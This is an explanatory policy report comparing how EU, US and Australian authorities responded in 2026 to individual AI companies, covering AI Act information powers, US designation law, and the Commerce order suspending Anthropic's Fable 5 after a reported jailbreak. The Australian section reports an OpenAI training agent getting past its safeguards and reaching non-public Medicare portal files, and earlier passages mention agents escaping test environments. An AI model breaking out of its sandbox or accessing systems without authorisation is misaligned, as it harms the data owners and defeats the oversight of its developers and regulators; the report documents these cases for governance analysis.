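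The requests were titled "Simple request for information". Elsewhere in EU law, including the AI Act's rules for some AI systems, a company may decline to answer a simple request and risks a fine only if it answers misleadingly. But Article 91, which governs requests to model providers, has no separate rule for simple requests. Under it, the provider "shall supply the information requested", so a company that did not answer because of the title would be taking a risk.

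The AI Office describes informal technical talks as its "first tool of choice" and its formal powers as a next step if those talks are not enough. If written answers do not satisfy the Commission, it can test the model. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows the Commission to request source code, model weights and every level of access that the provider gives its own employees. The Commission can also make the provider switch off logging so that the company cannot watch the evaluation. No US instrument described here routinely gives officials comparable access.

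The same regulation lets the Commission keep a model off the market temporarily, before formal proceedings begin, if it sees an urgent risk of serious damage and an apparent breach of the Act. In its *Consultation Response to AI Office Consultation on Detailed Arrangements* (2026), the technology industry association CCIA Europe objected to this power in the draft, arguing that the AI Act allows such measures only against AI systems, not models, and that the draft gave providers no right to be heard first. The final regulation keeps the power, and its paragraph on interim measures still does not mention a hearing. This power is probably the easiest part of the regulation to challenge, because the Commission cannot use an implementing regulation to give itself powers it does not have under the Act.

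A company that only has to answer questions has narrower grounds for resistance. It can argue that the AI Act does not cover the conduct. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that lawyers dispute whether the Act reaches the summer's incidents, because the agents were still in testing. According to a Commission official cited in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, the rules do not apply during testing but do once a model escapes and affects the EU market, as in the Hugging Face attack. Under that reading, the Act covers the cases people worry about. But it also means that an accident could suddenly bring a company under the Act, which is hard to support from the Act's definition of placing a model on the market.

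EU competition law suggests two further defences. In 2016 the Court of Justice annulled a Commission demand to HeidelbergCement, a building materials company, because the stated reasons were too vague for the company to see why the Commission needed so much information. Under the *Orkem* judgment of 1989, the Commission can demand facts and existing documents, but not answers that amount to a confession. A court would probably apply similar principles to the AI Act. The Commission could then ask a company when its engineers first saw the agents leave the test environment, but might not be able to ask why it failed to control them.

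Business secrets in the answers stay confidential. If the Commission opens proceedings that could end in a fine, the company gets at least 21 days to respond to the preliminary findings and can see the documents those findings mention. Its outside lawyers and technical experts can normally see the rest of the file without redactions if they promise not to show it to the company.

### What designation adds

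Unlike an investigation, which starts with a suspicion, designation starts with general criteria. EU platform law and US financial regulation show what procedure can add when a government designates a company, and how long the process can take.

Once the Commission designates a service under the Digital Services Act, as it did ChatGPT, the service has four months to comply with extra duties. These include assessing its risks, paying for an audit and giving data to researchers. The service can lose the designation if its user numbers stay below the 45 million threshold for a year. The Commission can also question designated services more easily. Fast Company's *Europe—worried about AI risks like deepfakes and hallucinations—still has questions* reports that the Commission sent questionnaires about generative AI to eight of them in 2024, including Bing, Instagram and X.

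Companies can ask the EU's General Court to annul a designation, but when the criterion is a number, they can dispute little except the count. Zalando, an online clothes shop, argued in 2023 that the Commission should count only the customers who saw goods from outside sellers, not those who saw Zalando's own stock. The court rejected this in 2025 because Zalando could not tell the two groups apart. Later that year it rejected a challenge from Amazon, which had argued, among other things, that the threshold treated large marketplaces unequally.

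The American precedent relies much more on judgement. After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress created the Financial Stability Oversight Council, a group of regulators that the Treasury Secretary chairs. The council can designate a non-bank financial company as a possible threat to the whole financial system if two-thirds of its voting members, including the Secretary, agree. The Federal Reserve then supervises the company. The statute lists factors for the council to weigh, such as the company's debts and its connections to other firms, but sets no numerical threshold for designation. Instead, it requires the council to give written notice with reasons, offer a hearing, explain its final decision and reconsider it every year. The company has 30 days to sue.

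The council designated MetLife, a large insurer, in December 2014. MetLife sued, and in March 2016 a federal judge rescinded the designation. She found that the council's own guidance committed it to assessing how vulnerable a company was to financial distress, but that it had assumed MetLife's distress and considered what would follow, without admitting the change in approach. She also found that it had estimated the harm to others without enough evidence of actual losses, and had refused to consider what designation would cost MetLife. She thought the cost mattered because a heavy burden could itself weaken the company. The government appealed and later dropped the case.

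MetLife won because the regulator had not followed or properly explained its own method; MetLife did not have to show that it was safe. An AI regulator could lose in the same way if it promised to test how likely misuse was, then designated one developer for its model's dangerous hacking ability after testing only how much harm misuse would cause. Whether the regulator also had to consider costs would depend on the wording of its statute.

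The procedure made the council's decision easier to check, but establishing that the designation was unlawful still took 15 months. A designation tied to one AI model might be irrelevant by then. A designation tied to the developer would last longer, so any mistake in it would also last longer.

### Limits on singling out a company in US law

The protections a company has depend on what the government is doing to it.

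| Limit | Demand for information | Designation or restriction | General disclosure law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bill of Attainder Clause | Does not apply, unless the demand is really a punishment in a statute | Applies if a legislature names the company and punishes it | Does not apply |
| Equal protection for a "class of one" | Applies in principle, but companies rarely win | Applies, but any rational reason is enough | Requires only a rational threshold |
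| Review for arbitrary agency action | Rarely available before the agency acts on the answer | The strongest protection | Applies to an agency's rules, not to a statute |
| First Amendment | Mainly stops retaliation | Applies if the measure burdens speech | The most serious threat |

The Constitution forbids Congress and the states from passing a bill of attainder, a law that singles out a person and punishes them without a trial. Lower courts have generally applied this protection to companies or assumed that it applies. Naming a person does not by itself make a law a bill of attainder. In *Nixon v. Administrator of General Services* (1977), Richard Nixon challenged a law that took control of his presidential papers and tapes and mentioned no other president. The Supreme Court upheld the law, calling him "a legitimate class of one" because his papers were the ones at risk of destruction.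 The Court asked whether the burden resembled historical punishments such as imprisonment or banishment, whether the law reasonably served a purpose other than punishment, and whether Congress had meant to punish.

The case matters for disclosure because the law covered only one man's records. For similar reasons, courts would probably uphold a statute ordering OpenAI to preserve and hand over its agents' logs, at least if Congress could explain why those logs mattered more than other companies'.

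Courts can uphold even a costly restriction on one company. In 2017 Congress barred federal agencies from using software from Kaspersky Lab, a Russian cybersecurity company. The federal appeals court in Washington upheld the ban in *Kaspersky Lab v. Department of Homeland Security* (2018). It found that Congress was protecting government networks from a possible Russian attack, and that losing one group of customers did not resemble a historical punishment. Congress did not have to choose the least burdensome measure. For the ban to fail on this ground, its burden would have to be so far out of proportion to its stated purpose that the purpose was not believable.

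The clause restrains legislatures, so it offers little protection against an ordinary FTC demand. A company facing an agency might instead argue that officials treated it unequally. In *Village of Willowbrook v. Olech* (2000), a village connected houses to its water supply in return for a 15-foot strip of land but demanded 33 feet from Grace Olech. The Supreme Court let her sue as a "class of one", which a person can do if officials intentionally treated her differently from others in a similar position and had no rational basis for it.

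An AI company would struggle on both points. Developers differ in their incidents, products and safeguards, so a true equivalent is hard to find. Officials can also rationally justify starting with the company that had the worst known incident. In *Engquist v. Oregon Department of Agriculture* (2008), the Supreme Court added that some decisions are discretionary by nature, and gave the example of a police officer who stops one speeding driver out of many. An investigator's choice of target looks much like the officer's.

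The Administrative Procedure Act is more useful once an agency has made a final decision, because it generally doesn't allow lawsuits before then, and a request for documents is usually a preliminary step. A court can set aside agency action that is "arbitrary" or "capricious", which includes ignoring an important part of the problem, contradicting the evidence, or treating similar cases differently without explanation. The judge in MetLife's case applied this standard. The Act does not cover Congress or the President personally. Congress has also excluded export-control decisions from most of this review, so the Act offers less protection against orders like the one Anthropic received in June 2026.

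### Compelled speech

The First Amendment restricts the government's power to make people speak as well as its power to silence them. Companies have used it mostly to challenge general laws, because those laws often require public statements.

The standard most favourable to disclosure comes from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985). An Ohio lawyer had advertised that clients who lost would owe no fees, without mentioning that they might owe court costs. The Supreme Court let the state require the missing information. A government may make a business disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about its services if the duty is reasonably related to a legitimate interest, such as preventing deception, and is not unjustified or unduly burdensome. Most disclosure laws can meet that test, so litigants often dispute whether it applies.

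*X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024) concerned a California law that required large social media companies to report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech and disinformation. The company that runs X argued that the state was forcing it to take positions on controversial subjects. The federal appeals court for the western states agreed that these reports were not ordinary commercial speech and applied strict scrutiny, under which a law must serve a compelling interest by the narrowest means. It found that the disputed provisions would probably fail this test, and California later agreed not to enforce them.

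The court ruled against the law in that case even though it applied to every social media company above a revenue threshold. A few weeks earlier, in *NetChoice v. Bonta*, the same court had ruled against a duty on online businesses to assess and report how their products might harm children, because it thought the state was asking companies to give opinions and to censor other people's content.

These rulings threaten some parts of SB 53 and its counterparts more than others. A model's release date and supported languages are plain facts. A safety framework is harder to classify because the state decides the topics and the company writes the policy. A summary of catastrophic risk is the most exposed because it requires a judgement about danger, on which experts disagree. The state's best reply is that these laws require a company to report on its own tests and precautions for weapons, hacking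 and loss of control, not on which opinions it lets people express. That makes them look more like product safety reporting rules than the law in X's case. The argument is good, but *Zauderer* concerned advertising, and the Supreme Court has not said how far it extends to reports like these.

Confidential reports carry less risk because the company does not have to tell the public anything. An ordinary subpoena rarely raises a compelled-speech problem for the same reason. Because officials choose the recipient, a single-firm demand is more likely to look like retaliation, as in the Media Matters case. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon raises the same concern about retaliation, but over a measure much harsher than a request.

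In *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), the Supreme Court also upheld a statute that names a company and affects speech. The law required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or see it banned in the US. The Court assumed that the First Amendment applied and asked whether the law served an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech, without burdening substantially more speech than necessary. It accepted Congress's concern that China could collect data on some 170 million American users. The Court found that TikTok's size and foreign control justified treating it differently from other apps, but stressed that its ruling was narrow. The appeals court had rejected TikTok's argument that the law was a bill of attainder.

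A law that forced one American AI developer to publish its test results would need a reason specific to that developer. A serious incident at the company might be enough for a while, but that reason would look much weaker if two competitors then had the same kind of incident and Congress did not extend the law to them.

### Equal treatment and proportionality in the EU

EU law has no exact counterpart to the Bill of Attainder Clause. Courts instead hold EU institutions to two broad principles, whether the institutions are making general rules or decisions about one company.

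The principle of equal treatment bars an institution from treating comparable situations differently, or different situations alike, without an objective justification. If the Commission questioned Anthropic about an escaped agent, it could justify not questioning a company that had no such incident. The Commission would find it harder to justify designating one model and ignoring another that scored the same on the criteria in the AI Act. The principle is more useful for challenging unequal duties than unequal enforcement, because a company that has broken the law generally cannot escape a fine by showing that a competitor did the same and was not fined.

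Proportionality means that a measure must be suitable for a legitimate aim, go no further than necessary, and not impose a burden out of proportion to its benefit. This applies even to requests for information. If the Commission wants to know when an agent escaped, it can ask for that week's logs, but it would need a much better reason to ask for every log since the company's founding. Hawley's letter made a roughly equivalent request about incidents, and a US court would probably allow a committee to demand that much by subpoena.

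## What happened in 2026 when governments responded to individual companies?

In June 2026, a letter from the US Commerce Department led Anthropic to shut down its two newest models worldwide. The White House was setting up a common review for all frontier developers at the time, but officials handled the early cases company by company and have not published the finished rules. Also that month, an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government health portal, and Australia later proposed duties for the whole industry.

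### The Commerce Department's order

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), both run on the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against misuse for hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of trusted partners for defending computer systems.

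Two days later Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told administration officials that its researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards (a "jailbreak"). At least five other companies also called officials that night or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). On Friday 12 June, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic told Axios that at 1 p.m. the government gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing an unspecified "national security threat". A source close to Anthropic said that the company had told the government about the release several times beforehand and that nobody had objected.

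The order arrived at 5:21 p.m. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reports that Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wrote that Anthropic needed a licence before exporting either model to any country or to any "foreign person" anywhere. The requirement also covered Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. Users had lost access by about 10 p.m., though Anthropic's older models stayed available.

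The Commerce Department used an "is-informed" letter, which privately tells a company that it now needs a licence for certain exports. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that the department sends these letters fairly often to companies that sell chips and chip-making equipment to China, and does not publish them. But Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls this case the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

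The order's legal basis was weak in two places. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies the two provisions that Lutnick cited. One allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other covers exports that might reach the military-intelligence services of certain countries, such as China and Russia, but the order applied to foreigners from every country, including US allies.

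Commerce also treated using a model over the internet as an export, although it had concluded in published opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to cloud software is not an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that a Fable user sends a prompt and gets an answer but never sees the model's weights or source code. Commerce could reply that a foreign laboratory might use those answers for distillation, but export rules do not treat giving someone a finished program as releasing its source code, even though a skilled person can sometimes reconstruct that code.

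A court may never settle these questions. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to overturn the order, and the government lifted the controls a week later.

### Unpublished reasons and Anthropic's objection

The letter cited laws but gave no facts. The public could read it only because Bloomberg published it on 16 June. People learned the government's reasons mostly from unnamed officials and from Anthropic.

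Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), issued on the day of the order, that it had received only verbal evidence of a jailbreak. It said the technique amounted to asking Fable 5 to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. Anthropic later tested other models on the flaws in Amazon's report, and several less capable models found the same ones. Amazon's researchers had also got Fable 5 to show how an attacker could exploit one flaw. Every model Anthropic tested could do the same, including its own much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

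Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result. Katie Moussouris, a security executive who read Amazon's report, agreed that the government's response seemed out of proportion, but Anthropic had given her the report. But the objection had wider support. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) reports that more than 80 cybersecurity executives signed an open letter calling the threat overstated.

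Anthropic said officials should be able to block unsafe releases through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", and that this order met none of those conditions. It also argued that no developer can make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks, so applying the same standard to every developer would stop nearly all new releases.

### The terms of restoration

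On 18 June, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House of Representatives wrote to Lutnick. Their letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), asked whether Commerce had evaluated all models against the same standard, and whether it had sent or planned to send similar letters to other developers. It also asked whether Anthropic had seen the evidence and had a chance to fix the problem first.

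On 26 June, Lutnick let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations, but Fable 5 stayed offline. Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the list covered more than 100 US companies and federal agencies. The government has not published how it chose them, and Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

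Commerce withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 to the public on 1 July. Sources therefore put the shutdown at 18 or 19 days, depending on whether they count to the end of the controls or the return of access.

Lutnick's final letter lists three commitments by Anthropic: to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and to inform the government of malicious activity. Anthropic's public account is more specific. The company promised to give officials early access to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards. It would also notify officials of significant jailbreaks and send them its threat reports before publication.

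The order therefore produced disclosure, but from one company and mostly to the government. Anthropic also trained a new filter that it says blocks the technique in Amazon's report in more than 99% of cases, but also blocks harmless coding requests more often.

Commerce can reimpose the licence requirement if Anthropic breaks its commitments or if "circumstances change". Spencer Fane notes that the letter sets no criteria for this and provides no notice, hearing or appeal. The exact terms of Anthropic's commitments are not public, unlike those of an FTC consent order.

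### Did the government single Anthropic out?

An administration official told Axios that the government did not see other models as national security threats because none surpassed the bar Mythos had set. The official added that any model at that level would have to go through the administration. A source familiar with the government's thinking blamed Anthropic for a "lack of seriousness" and said the order would never have happened if the company had moved to fix the problem or pause access.

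Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce bureau in charge of export controls, defended the order before a House committee in July. He said it was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks and not on a phone call, according to S&P Global (2026). He also confirmed that other departments had not reviewed the order and said they did not need to. The State, Defense and Energy departments normally review applications for export licences.

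The government's reason for the order and Anthropic's test results can both be correct. Anthropic says Mythos 5 is better than any other model at finding and exploiting software flaws. Since Fable 5 is the same model with stronger safeguards, a hole in those safeguards could be more dangerous than a similar hole in a weaker model's. But according to Anthropic, this hole gave access only to abilities that weaker models also have. To justify the order, the government would need evidence that the same technique, or one like it, could give access to the abilities that weaker models lack. It may have such evidence, but it has not published any.

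OpenAI's GPT-5.6 is the closest comparison. Two weeks after Commerce imposed a binding order on Anthropic, the government asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6's release, and OpenAI agreed. Anthropic's model, by contrast, was already on sale, and the company had refused to withdraw it voluntarily. The government might have treated the companies differently because of the timing, Anthropic's refusal or hostility towards Anthropic, and nobody can tell which without the government's evaluations of both models.

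The suspicion of hostility comes mainly from Anthropic's earlier dispute with the Pentagon. The company had a $200 million contract but refused to let the military use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February, President Trump and Pete Hegseth, the head of the Pentagon, announced on social media that they would remove Anthropic from the government's supply chain. Hegseth formally determined on 3 March that the company was a supply-chain risk, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. The Pentagon then ordered Anthropic's products removed from its systems within 180 days and barred contractors from using them in Pentagon work.

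The designation did not require Anthropic to disclose anything, but the litigation over it addressed whether officials were retaliating. The Pentagon had made designations under two statutes, and Anthropic challenged them in separate courts. On 27 August, a federal judge in California set aside one designation because the statute requires a risk of sabotage or subversion by an adversary. The judge also found that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for its public statements on AI (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, 2026).

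On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The statute covers the risk that "any person" may manipulate a product. The majority held that training Claude to refuse certain tasks was manipulation, even with what it called "noble intentions", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). It also held that urgency excused the lack of advance process, and found that the designation was a response to failed contract negotiations, not to Anthropic's speech. The two courts therefore interpreted different laws and also disagreed about the government's motive.

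Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*), and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The full court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse predicted that it would probably take the case (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*). He noted that the court had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Meanwhile, the Pentagon can continue to exclude Anthropic, but the ruling does not bar the company from the rest of the federal government.

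This evidence does not show why Commerce acted in June. The California ruling is evidence of retaliation by a different department, three months earlier, over a different subject. Commerce lifted the controls within three weeks, which is some evidence that it did not want to punish Anthropic, though it kept the power to reimpose them. Whether the government singled Anthropic out is still unknown, and Commerce could do much to answer that question by publishing the standard it used and the models it compared.

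### A common process that outsiders cannot check

Ten days before the order to Anthropic, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which created a review process open to every developer. The executive order, published as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave officials 60 days to develop a classified test of how well AI models can carry out cyber operations. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

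Under the order, developers can ask whether a model is covered. If it is, they can give the government access for up to 30 days and help choose "trusted partners" who will use it early. The 30-day period comes before release to those partners, though press accounts often describe it as a review before public release. The public could therefore wait longer than 30 days.

Participation is voluntary, and the order states that nothing in this part authorises mandatory licensing. Commerce nevertheless imposed a licence requirement on Anthropic within two weeks. Commerce relied on powers it claimed under other laws, so the requirement did not formally break the order, but it gave companies a strong reason to volunteer. At the July hearing, Kessler said companies now knew that his bureau had "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's spread if they did not follow the order's process.

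As written, the process is model-neutral, since the NSA should designate any model that passes the threshold, no matter who built it. But officials were making requests to individual companies before the process was ready.

OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6 to the government and, on 26 June, released it only to a small group of customers whose names it had shared with officials. This restricted release lasted two weeks, according to *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI Framework* (De Mooy, 2026). That is shorter than the 30 days in the executive order, but the order doesn't define when the period starts, what would justify an extension or what happens when it ends. OpenAI complied but said such reviews were not sustainable, according to Axios.

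Officials were also pressing Meta to submit its models for evaluation. In late June, Engadget's *US government reportedly urging Meta to share its AI models* described Meta as the only major developer that had not agreed to share them. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Microsoft had already agreed. Meta said it was working through the details and hoped to sign an agreement soon.

The government was trying to get Meta to accept what its competitors had accepted, so pressure on one company could have made treatment more equal, but it is hard to know whether it did. Engadget considered Meta's latest model, Muse Spark, slightly less powerful than other companies' best models. The request made sense if every major developer had to take part, but if the rule was based on capability, Muse Spark might have fallen below the threshold for review. The government had published neither rule, so Meta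 could not check which one applied.

The administration finished the framework on 1 August and decided to keep it secret. According to Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, it showed the framework to selected technology companies that month and generally left out smaller and open-source developers. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology led a letter from more than 25 organisations on the left and right asking the White House to publish it.

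Secrecy makes it hard to check whether companies are treated equally. Suppose, as an invented example, that the NSA's threshold is 60 out of 100 hacking tasks. Company A's model completes 65 and spends 30 days in review, while company B's model completes 80 and spends five. This looks unfair to A, whose weaker model waited six times as long. If the scores were swapped, the longer review of A's model would look reasonable. In both cases, outsiders would see only that A's model came out later.

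A would know how long its own review took, and perhaps its own score, but not B's. Even if A learned B's score and found that officials had treated A worse, it could not sue to enforce the executive order, which expressly creates no rights against the government.

The government has good reasons to keep the test itself secret. Companies might train their models to it, and attackers might learn from it which techniques worry the government. But De Mooy points out that export rules have long included public thresholds, such as the length of encryption keys, while the government's methods of assessment have stayed classified. Officials could similarly publish the kinds of capability that trigger a review without publishing the test's tasks.

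She also proposes yearly figures on how many models the government reviewed, how long it took and what it decided. In the example, these figures would show that one review took five days and another 30, but not whether the difference was justified. Someone with access to the scores, such as an inspector general, would have to check that.

The public may instead get less information than before. Days after Trump signed the order, the administration reportedly told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce office that tests AI models, to stop publishing its assessments. The assessments could have helped outsiders judge whether the government was treating similar models alike.

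### Australia's response to an OpenAI incident

Also in June 2026, a prototype OpenAI agent got past its safeguards during training. While researching public medical spending, it gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. iTnews reports that the agent reached both public and non-public files, and that the incident also affected other federal and state data stores. OpenAI's review found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records.

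The public learned of the breach only in late September. OpenAI says it did not know about it until August, according to CNA's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. The Australian government called the disclosure inadequate.

This delay had two causes, and a reporting deadline would address only one of them. If OpenAI had been required to report the breach within 72 hours of learning about it, officials would have heard in August, but not in June or July, when OpenAI did not yet know. Better monitoring of agents in training, or by the departments that ran the systems, might have shortened that earlier part of the delay. Australia has ordered a government-wide check, due by March 2027, for weaknesses that AI agents could exploit.

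The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet led a rapid review, which made 18 recommendations, and the government accepted them all. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the review recommended considering mandatory, time-limited reports of misaligned behaviour (conduct that departs from what the developer intended) and of cyber incidents involving agents. The review also recommended exploring legal protection for companies that report incidents and near misses, and considering criminal law reform for serious misconduct.

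On 10 November, it announced a plan that goes beyond incident reports. All frontier AI companies that wish to operate in Australia would have to:

- keep security controls in place throughout development and deployment
- identify and manage serious risks from their models
- allow independent evaluation of the models
- notify the government of incidents rapidly
- maintain and publish safety and security frameworks
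- respond to new standards and rules as the technology changes.

A new regulator would enforce these duties with significant penalties. If Parliament passes the bill, Australia will have responded to one company's failure with a rule that also covers its competitors. OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledged to Parliament in October that reporting such breaches to the authorities was voluntary. It will remain voluntary until the law takes effect, and the government does not plan to introduce the bill until 2027.

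The plan does not yet define a frontier AI company or an incident. It also does not yet set the deadline for reporting incidents or the size of the penalties.

It is also unclear whether Australia will limit how regulators can use what a company reports. In October, a parliamentary committee recommended that when a company voluntarily discloses information about an incident, that information should have some protection from being used against the company in enforcement. Without such protection, a company that discovers a breach before anyone else may be slower to admit it, but too much protection might make it hard for the regulator to penalise the conduct that the report reveals. The government has agreed to explore the idea but did not mention it in the November plan.

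### Comparing the three responses

| | Commerce order to Anthropic | US review under Executive Order 14409 | Australian plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A reported way around Fable 5's safeguards | A model's score on a classified cyber test | An OpenAI agent's access to a Medicare portal |
| Addressee | Anthropic | Any developer with a covered model, voluntarily | All frontier AI companies that operate in Australia |
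| Published criteria | None | None for coverage; a 30-day limit on early access | Six general duties, but no coverage threshold yet |
| Reasons | Legal provisions, without facts | General purpose only; no duty to explain individual decisions | A public incident and published recommendations |
| Appeal | None in the letters | None in the executive order | Not yet specified |
| Effect on rivals | No direct duty, but a warning to cooperate | Large companies saw the framework; most smaller ones did not | The same duties, if they meet the definition |

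Commerce had a binding order in force within a day of Amazon's call, while Australia will not introduce a bill until at least half a year after the June incident. If Fable 5 had put hospitals or power grids in immediate danger, Australia's method would have been far too slow.

Commerce's speed explains only part of the secrecy. Holding a hearing that Friday afternoon would have delayed the order, but the department could have published an unclassified explanation over the following week, while the models were offline and customers were looking for replacements. Australia's review, by contrast, ended with recommendations that OpenAI's competitors could read before the government drafted a law that would apply to them.

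## How have companies and lawmakers argued over the choice?

*Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026) reported that after the June order to Anthropic, some AI executives who had backed President Trump's deregulation complained that his ad hoc interventions were worse than anything President Biden had proposed. Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* (2026) said the industry worried most about uncertainty, because without clear rules a company has to manage personalities and politics as well as policy.

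The large developers mostly want some kind of common rule. *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) compares the policy statements of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Meta, and none of the proposals it summarises singles out a competitor. The companies disagree about what to disclose, who may stop a model, and whether states can be stricter than Congress.

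### Anthropic's proposals before the leaked bill

In June 2025, Republicans in Congress proposed to stop states from regulating AI for ten years. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called this "too blunt" and asked for a national transparency standard instead, as CNA's *Anthropic CEO says proposed 10-year ban on state AI regulation 'too blunt'* reports. The standard would require developers of powerful models to publish how they planned to test for and reduce national security and other risks, and to say before each release what they had done to make the model safe. Amodei said that Anthropic already published this information and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had similar policies, but he thought a law might become necessary because companies could lose their reasons to disclose as models grew more powerful.

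Anthropic's transparency proposal the following month applied these duties only to the largest developers, by revenue or spending. It named no company.

Brennan, Kak and Myers West (2025), critics on the left, warned in *The Storm Clouds Looming Past the State Moratorium* that industry might write a weak federal disclosure law that also stopped states from passing stricter ones. They pointed to facial recognition, where several technology companies had gone from opposing regulation to supporting mild versions of it. Microsoft backed a Washington State law that made audits optional, while many campaigners wanted to ban police from using the technology.

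The Advanced AI Framework of June 2026 went well beyond disclosure, proposing a new agency that could test frontier models and block the release of any that posed a significant risk of catastrophic harm. Pielemeier and colleagues say its approach to transparency is the most extensive of the five companies' proposals. Developers would have 15 days to report stolen model weights, whereas the state laws require a report only if somebody is hurt. To keep assessors independent, the framework suggests assigning them to developers at random.

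The framework also opposed letting federal law displace state law (preemption) unless Congress adopted standards at least as strong as the framework's. No developer has made a clearer commitment to equal treatment than the framework's equal-standards principle.

### OpenAI's change of position

In 2025, OpenAI proposed that any federal requirements on AI companies should be voluntary, according to Brennan and colleagues. By 9 September 2026, it was asking for mandatory national rules (Reuters, *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*). Later that month, Sam Altman said OpenAI would welcome a federal framework with consistent safety requirements across the industry, but companies should start work without waiting for one (The Free Press Journal, *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*).

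OpenAI has said more about state laws than its competitors have. It wants every state law to require a public safety framework, incident reports and independent audits. Chris Lehane, its head of global affairs, calls the approach "reverse federalism", in which states pass matching laws that serve as a bridge to a national standard. The federal government would keep national security and highly technical reviews, and states would lead on subjects such as child safety. In March, OpenAI had already urged other states to follow California and New York, according to Daily Tribune's *ONE AI RULE* (2026).

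OpenAI's plan for federal testing would make Commerce's Center for AI Standards and Innovation the government's main testing body, but Pielemeier and colleagues note that the plan doesn't address whether the office should be able to halt a release. *White House to meet with top AI companies* (Gold, 2026) reports that Lehane asked in August for a federal review with "defined criteria, timelines" and a process that lets companies deploy models safely and quickly. If the government published those criteria and timelines, a company could at least check whether the review of its model had followed them.

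On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published a statement on superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that the two men called for shared industry standards that would set changing limits on how far AI may surpass people and require developers to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each capability threshold.

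The statement also gives a company's reason for wanting all developers under the same rule. In September, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models at what it called a "real competitive cost", without knowing whether other laboratories followed comparable standards. According to Infobae's *OpenAI sobre la superinteligencia* (2026), Altman and Brockman want standards that suit different technical approaches and can be applied consistently by a regulator, though they accept that interpreting them will take some judgement.

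They suggest basing the thresholds on perplexity, together with other evaluations. A language model gives a probability to each possible next word, and perplexity measures how well it predicted the words that actually came next, with lower scores being better. Perplexity is *e* raised to the average negative natural logarithm of the probabilities the model gave to those words. A model that gave every correct word a probability of 1/8 has a perplexity of 8, as if it were always guessing among eight equally likely words.

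Regulators could apply this measure more evenly than their own impressions of how dangerous a model is, but only if all companies used the same text and split it into words or pieces of words in the same way. The same model can score 8 on news articles and 15 on legal contracts. Models also do better on text they saw in training, so somebody would have to keep the test text secret. OpenAI has decided to publish its own progress on the measure, but its decision does not oblige other companies to do the same.

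### The July request to bring in Meta and xAI

Press accounts in July, citing The Information, said that OpenAI and Anthropic had jointly asked for a federal review process that would also bind Meta and xAI. The June order had recently held back an Anthropic model, and OpenAI had recently held one back at the government's request. Under a voluntary process, a competitor that stays out can release its models sooner.

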